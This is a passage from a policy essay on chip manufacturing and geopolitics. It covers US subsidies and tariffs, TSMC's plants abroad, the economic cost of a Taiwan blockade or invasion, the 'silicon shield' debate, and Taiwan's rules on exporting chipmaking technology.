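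TSMC, Samsung and Intel had similar help, but TSMC had customers waiting. TSMC is producing in volume and has brought its next plant forward, while Samsung is about two years late. In early 2025 Intel, which got the largest award, postponed the opening of its first Ohio plant from the middle of the decade to 2030 or 2031.

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of that was money Intel was already due to receive as CHIPS grants, and the rest came from a programme for secure military chips. The government also received the right to buy a further 5% if Intel stopped owning at least 51% of its foundry business. That discourages Intel from selling its factories, but the deal brought the company little new public money and no new manufacturing process or customers. Intel, which TSMC calls a formidable competitor, is still the only American company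 trying to make the most advanced processors for others, so supporting it is a way to avoid depending on TSMC, including its plants in Arizona.

Trump credits tariffs for TSMC's decision to build in the United States. The project dates from 2020, during his first term but before his chip tariffs and the CHIPS Act. TSMC cites demand from American customers. Tariff threats may well have influenced the $100 billion it added to its planned US investment in March 2025, but nobody outside the company can separate their effect from that of the AI boom.

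In January 2026, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced AI chips but exempted those for use in American data centres, so by itself the tariff gave accelerators made in Arizona no advantage over those made in Taiwan. The administration said that broader tariffs might follow.

A trade agreement with Taiwan, announced the same week, made that threat useful. Taiwanese companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government promised to guarantee another $250 billion of credit. In return, a chipmaker building an American plant could import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of any chip tariff during construction, and 1.5 times its capacity afterwards. A company building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month could import 50,000 a month duty-free during construction and 30,000 a month after that. The rule rewards companies more for starting plants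 than for finishing them, because the allowance shrinks once a plant is complete.

Local governments compete for plants too. TSMC has told Texas officials that a property tax cut would help decide whether it builds a $22.6 billion plant there, The Korea Times reports.

### What are other countries doing?

TSMC has nearly 20 fabrication and packaging plants in development, 13 of them in Taiwan and five or six abroad, according to Observer. Because most of the new plants are in Taiwan, the American share of production will rise more slowly than one would expect from the number of American plants.

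Hendrycks and colleagues say that China spends the equivalent of a CHIPS Act on its chip industry every year. This is plausible if it includes local government spending, tax breaks and cheap loans. The third round of China's national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), but will spend it over many years. TSMC alone plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, well above the $39 billion the CHIPS Act set aside for grants to chip plants, so spending on this scale is less unusual than it sounds. China has the money for chip plants but can't buy the best machines for them, so Huawei still makes a tiny fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does.

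Japan is paying for a TSMC plant that should make 3-nanometre chips from 2028, and for Rapidus, a new company that aims to make 2-nanometre chips from 2027. Neither company has made chips this advanced in Japan. The European Union set out in 2023 to make 20% of the world's chips by 2030, but the European Commission forecast in 2024 that the share would reach only 11.7%. Intel has since cancelled the large plant that Germany had offered to subsidise. TSMC's plant in Dresden is for chips used in cars and industrial machinery, not AI.

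Building an advanced chip plant makes little sense for most countries. A 2-nanometre plant costs about $30 billion, and one making 20,000 wafers a month could supply processors for five million accelerators a year, far more than almost any country would use. The recommendation that nations build advanced plants at home therefore applies only to a handful of large economies.

### Would a home plant end dependence on others?

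An American plant still needs foreign equipment and materials. ASML's machines depend on mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and Japanese companies supply much of the silicon and light-sensitive chemicals. Observer reports that TSMC is looking at equipment with fewer rare-earth parts because China could restrict their supply. In April 2026, during war in the Middle East, TSMC expected some chemicals and gases to become more expensive, though it had several suppliers and reserve stocks.

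These dependencies are less urgent than dependence on finished chips. If ASML stopped delivering machines, a plant could keep running the ones it had until they needed parts or repairs, whereas data centres couldn't grow if shipments of accelerators stopped. A country could also stockpile chemicals for some months, which is harder to do with chips because they become outdated in a few years.

A stronger objection is that the United States needs plants outside Taiwan, not necessarily at home. Most HBM already comes from South Korea, and an invasion of Taiwan might not interrupt that supply, so using scarce engineers and subsidies to copy the memory industry in Idaho could be wasteful. Fabrication and packaging are concentrated in Taiwan, but plants in Japan or South Korea could do them too. On this view, the United States should fund packaging first, because it is the smaller investment and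 processors made in Arizona can't become accelerators without it.

Allied production has its own risks. South Korea and Japan are close to China, and a war over Taiwan could close the sea and air routes to both. An ally might also keep scarce chips for itself or use them to bargain. Hendrycks and colleagues count bargaining power among the benefits of producing at home, and other governments could gain it the same way. American memory plants would therefore be useful mainly if a war spread beyond Taiwan, while packaging plants would be useful even if the fighting stayed there.

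Home production might also weaken the threat of a disabling attack. Suppose a rival destroyed 500,000 accelerators, about as many as a one-gigawatt campus holds. Replacing their processors would take 24,000 wafers, little more than a month's output from TSMC's first Arizona plant, plus the months that each wafer spends in production. A state that also made its own memory and did its own packaging could rebuild without anyone's permission, so a rival trying to stop its AI project would have reason to attack the chip plants as well. Ten of those plants would be on one campus in Phoenix, a city of more than 1.6 million people, although the strategy asks states to keep AI data centres away from cities.

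## What would moving chip production do to Taiwan?

Hendrycks and colleagues want chip plants at home because the West depends on Taiwan's factories. They expect a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to hurt Western AI much more than China's. They say many analysts put the chance of an invasion in the next decade at 10% or more, and they think an invasion could reverse the West's advantage in chips and perhaps leave China as the world's dominant power.

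This is a rough estimate of how long the reversal might take. The Institute for Progress expects China's compute to grow from 4.6 to 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027. If that happens and Chinese-made chips stay at about 35% of the total, Chinese factories will add about 1.5 million that year. Suppose an invasion at the end of 2026 cut off all new chips to the United States, while China kept every chip it now uses and its factories doubled their output each year. The table starts from three published estimates of the American lead.

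| American lead at the start | American compute (H100-equivalents) | Time for China to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 14 million | just under 3 years |
| 6 to 1 | 28 million | 4 years |
| 16 to 1 | 74 million | 5½ years |

Most of these assumptions favour China. It would probably lose the chips it rents abroad, and it still relies partly on foreign memory. The United States would still have processors from Arizona and, if the war didn't spread, memory from South Korea. But American chips would also age and break down with nothing to replace them, which would shorten the time China needs to take the lead. An invasion could give China that lead, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, but only if the West took years to replace Taiwan's factories.

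### How long would supply stop, and what would it cost?

In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that if Taiwan's foundries were permanently lost, the rest of the world would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace them. That is about as long as China needs to catch up in the first row of the table. Companies have since begun part of this work by starting plants in Arizona and Japan, but the AI boom has greatly increased the capacity that would need replacing, and a single new plant takes three to five years to reach full output.

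A blockade might stop the factories from working without damaging them. Taiwan imports almost all its fuel and can store only a couple of weeks' worth of natural gas. In July 2026 Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, warned that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economy ministry dismissed the warning and said the supply chain was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026).

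If a blockade shut the plants for six months and ruined the wafers inside them, customers would go about ten months without new AI chips, because making and packaging one takes about four months. If the world's AI compute would otherwise have doubled in a year, then after those ten months it would be a little over half of what it would have been. Chinese developers would suffer too, since most of their compute still comes from American-designed chips.

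Bloomberg Economics published the best-known estimate of the wider cost of a war, about $10 trillion, in January 2024. The table gives the share of annual output that each economy would lose in the first year.

| | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12% |
| China | 17% | 9% |
| United States | 7% | 3% |
| World | 10% | 5% |

The war scenario assumes that the United States joins the fighting, Taiwan's chip exports stop and trade between China and the West mostly collapses. In the blockade scenario, Taiwan loses its trade without a war. Rhodium Group estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions or any military response. It thought companies that use chips could lose up to $1.6 trillion of revenue a year. Unlike output, revenue counts a chip again in the price of the phone that contains it, so the two estimates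 can't be compared directly.

Both estimates are probably too low for chips now. Taiwan's semiconductor output was about NT$4.3 trillion in 2023 and should reach NT$8.4 trillion (about $260 billion) this year, according to figures the American envoy in Taipei cited to Focus Taiwan.

### Would the United States fight for Taiwan's factories?

Many people in Taiwan believe that costs like these protect the island. They call its chip industry a "silicon shield", a phrase that the journalist Craig Addison popularised in a 2001 book. The Casimir Pulaski Foundation's *180 kilometers that shape the global economy* puts Taiwan's share of the world's most advanced chips at about 90%. The argument combines two independent claims, that the United States would defend Taiwan to keep its supply of those chips and that China would hesitate to attack because it needs Taiwan's factories too.

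Vivek Ramaswamy said in 2023, as a Republican candidate for president, that the United States should be willing to fight for Taiwan until Americans could make their own chips, and that its commitment should change afterwards. He lost, but his remark shows that chips matter to at least part of the American debate about defending Taiwan, and why many people in Taiwan worry about TSMC's plants in Arizona.

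The history doesn't support this half of the argument very well. The United States armed Taiwan long before TSMC existed. When China fired missiles into the sea near the island in 1996, President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups, although TSMC was only nine years old and well behind the leading chipmakers. The United States has many other reasons to care about Taiwan, including its position on the sea routes to Japan and the credibility of American promises to allies.

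Dependence on Taiwan's chips could also make Washington more cautious. A war would stop the factories even if the United States won it, so a president who cared mainly about chips might prefer a deal that gave Beijing control of the island and kept the chips coming. So far, American officials have mostly responded by trying to reduce the dependence. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a trade show in Taipei in September 2026 that "concentration without resilience is a vulnerability", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan's chip prowess is built on democracy and rule of law* (2026).

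### Would China hold back to protect them?

China has a lot to lose. It spent about $385 billion on imported chips in 2024, more than on crude oil, and Taiwan is one of its main suppliers. Many of these chips go into phones and computers that Chinese workers assemble for foreign companies.

Capturing Taiwan's chip factories wouldn't replace what China lost. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make them inoperable, because they depend on a constant exchange of materials, software and engineering help with Europe, Japan and the United States. In 2021, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in the US Army War College's journal that Taiwan should threaten to destroy the plants itself if China invaded. Taiwan's defence minister rejected a similar idea from an American congressman in 2023, saying the armed forces wouldn't tolerate it. The threat would add little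 deterrence, since China already has to expect the plants to stop working if it invades.

Losing Taiwan's chips might not stop a government that wanted the island for other reasons. Beijing has claimed Taiwan since 1949 and shelled its outlying islands in the 1950s, before Taiwan made any chips. It has also accepted a shortage of compute for a political goal, blocking imports of Nvidia's H200 so that companies would buy Chinese chips. Bloomberg estimates that China would lose a sixth of its output in a war, much of it from lost trade and financial panic. A leader willing to accept all this probably wouldn't change course over the chips alone.

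Nobody can test either half of the argument. China hasn't invaded Taiwan, but it hadn't invaded before Taiwan made advanced chips either. The American navy and the difficulty of landing an army across the strait are enough to explain that.

### How do chip controls change the balance?

Chip controls reduce what China would lose if Taiwan's chip factories stopped. Chinese customers provided about a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2019 and about a tenth in 2024, after several rounds of American restrictions. The American rules of November 2026 go further. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* reports that TSMC has told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has an American licence. Some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process. They will now mostly have to use 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth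 memory or advanced packaging, and Chinese foundries can already make such chips.

Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in October 2026 that shipping restricted AI hardware to China would become a crime but gave no date, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. Prosecutors can currently charge smugglers only under other laws.

All this probably raises the risk of war, but any estimate of how much is guesswork. Controls don't affect most of China's losses from a war. If they removed a tenth of the cost in Bloomberg's war scenario, China would still lose 15% of its output, down from 17%. Controls may also slow the Chinese armed forces' use of AI, which would make an invasion harder.

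The larger danger comes from combining the controls with a race for superintelligence. Once Taiwan's best factories supply only China's rivals, stopping them becomes a way to disable Western AI with little harm to Chinese AI. It would do more damage than a strike on any single data centre, without hitting American soil. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that scholars since Thucydides have treated the fear of being overtaken as a cause of war, and argue that an AI race would intensify that fear. They also judge that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so this motive may be weak for now. It would grow if Beijing came to believe that American AI was about to pull away.

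### Do American plants make Taiwan less safe?

Analysts disagree even about whether moving chip production abroad would make Taiwan more or less secure. Opposition politicians in Taiwan think TSMC's overseas plants weaken the protection the island gets from its chip industry. When TSMC announced an extra $100 billion for Arizona in March 2025, Fu Kun-chi of the Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party, asked what would become of Taiwan's security if the company turned into the "American Semiconductor Manufacturing Company" (Michigan Public, 2025). Former president Ma Ying-jeou called the deal a major national security crisis. Hsu (2022), a former KMT legislator, took the milder view that TSMC could spread its factories abroad up to a point before Taiwan lost its protection.

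Others think the plants tie Taiwan and the United States together. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues in *All-In on AI* that Taiwan's large investments in the United States and joint work on AI chips could strengthen the shield. *Rethinking Taiwan's Silicon Shield in an Era of Managed Diffusion* (Ketagalan Media, 2026) makes a similar case, and takes Beijing's opposition to the January 2026 trade deal as a sign that China worries more about a chip alliance than about the money involved. But Beijing objects to most official dealings between Washington and Taipei, so its opposition to this deal is weak evidence of that.

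The plants might also help Taiwan because a president would have less to fear from joining a war if American AI companies could keep getting chips during it. American plants make the island less safe if chips are the main reason to defend it, but safer if the United States would defend it for other reasons and worries mostly about the losses from a war. The 1996 crisis suggests that there are other reasons, but a president's view matters more than the history, and Trump has accused Taiwan of stealing the American chip business.

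In the master's thesis *From Unconditional to Conditional*, Phillips (2026) expects 2027 to 2030 to be a period of vulnerability, as new plants open abroad and the American commitment becomes less certain. But the best time for China to attack would depend on its aim. The plants would give it less reason to attack Taiwan to cripple Western AI, so if that were its aim, it would do best to attack before they were finished. They would also make Washington need Taiwan less, which would give China more reason to go to war for the island itself, and it would do better to wait for that if it wanted to avoid fighting the United States.

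### What will Taiwan let TSMC move?

Taiwan's government approves of the American plants but wants to keep most of the industry at home. The economy ministry says its three priorities are to keep the largest capacity, the most advanced technology and the most complete supply chain on the island. It also reviews large investments abroad. By September 2026 it had approved $44 billion of TSMC's planned $265 billion in the United States, according to The Tribune's *Taiwan clears USD 44 billion in TSMC investments for United States expansion*. The government could in principle still refuse the rest.

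American officials have asked for much more. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed in September 2025 that each country make half of the chips, which Taiwan rejected. In January 2026 Lutnick said the goal was to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, and that tariffs would probably rise to 100% otherwise. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led Taiwan's tariff talks, called this "impossible" the following month, according to Newsmax's *Taiwan* (2026). When President Trump predicted that the United States would have half of the world's chipmaking capacity by the end of his term, Kung replied that it would never build as many plants as Taiwan has, *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026) reports.

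TSMC's plans support Kung's view. It has 19 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and plans 13 more there, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). It plans 12 in the United States. If it built them all, Taiwan would have 32 of the 44, or 73%. Plants differ in size, but these plans fall well short of Lutnick's 40%.

Taiwan used to require TSMC's overseas plants to stay at least one generation behind its best process. In early 2025 J.W. Kuo, then the economy minister, said that making 2-nanometre chips in the United States was TSMC's own decision, according to The Bamboo Works' *Taiwan lifts advanced chip manufacturing export restrictions for U.S*. A few months later the legislature gave the government power to reject or cancel overseas investments that harm national security or the economy, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Taiwan's government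 strengthens 'silicon shield'*.

Officials then adopted a stricter rule called N-2, under which TSMC can take a process abroad only when it is two generations behind the best one at home. Lin Fa-jeng, a deputy minister at the science council, told legislators that, for example, TSMC could export its 1.6-nanometre process only after developing a 1.4- or 1.2-nanometre one in Taiwan, according to TVBS News. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* puts the resulting delay at two to four years, depending on how officials count generations.

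How they count generations could decide whether TSMC's current schedule is legal. Arizona should start making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027 and 2-nanometre chips around 2029. Taiwan has made 2-nanometre chips since late 2025, and TSMC expects to start its 1.6-nanometre process, an improved version of the 2-nanometre one, in 2027 and its 1.4-nanometre process in 2028. If the 1.6-nanometre process counts as a generation, both Arizona dates fit the rule. If it doesn't, the 3-nanometre plant, and probably the 2-nanometre one, would be one generation behind instead of two. TSMC's proposed Texas plant would be safer under either count, since Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* reports that it wouldn't make 2-nanometre chips until 2031.

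In February 2026 the KMT announced a tougher bill that would limit the size of overseas factories and require the legislature's approval for exports of advanced chip technology, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). The KMT and its smaller ally hold a majority in the legislature. Kung warned that if companies couldn't use technology developed in Taiwan in their foreign plants, they might move the research abroad instead, the Bulgarian news site Fakti reported. Yih (2026), in *The Case Against the Proposed Chip Security Act in Taiwan*, objects that the law would draw legislators into private investment decisions.

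The Stimson Center's *Semiconductor Nationalism and the Global Chip Supply Chain* pointed out that keeping the newest chips in Taiwan undercuts the American reason for paying for plants, before the first one opened. The conflict is smaller for AI chips because they run about a generation behind the best process anyway. Nvidia's latest chips use 3-nanometre processors, although TSMC already makes 2-nanometre ones. Under N-2, American plants could make AI chips one generation older than Taiwan's. Those chips would use more electricity for the same work, but that is a much smaller problem than having no new chips.
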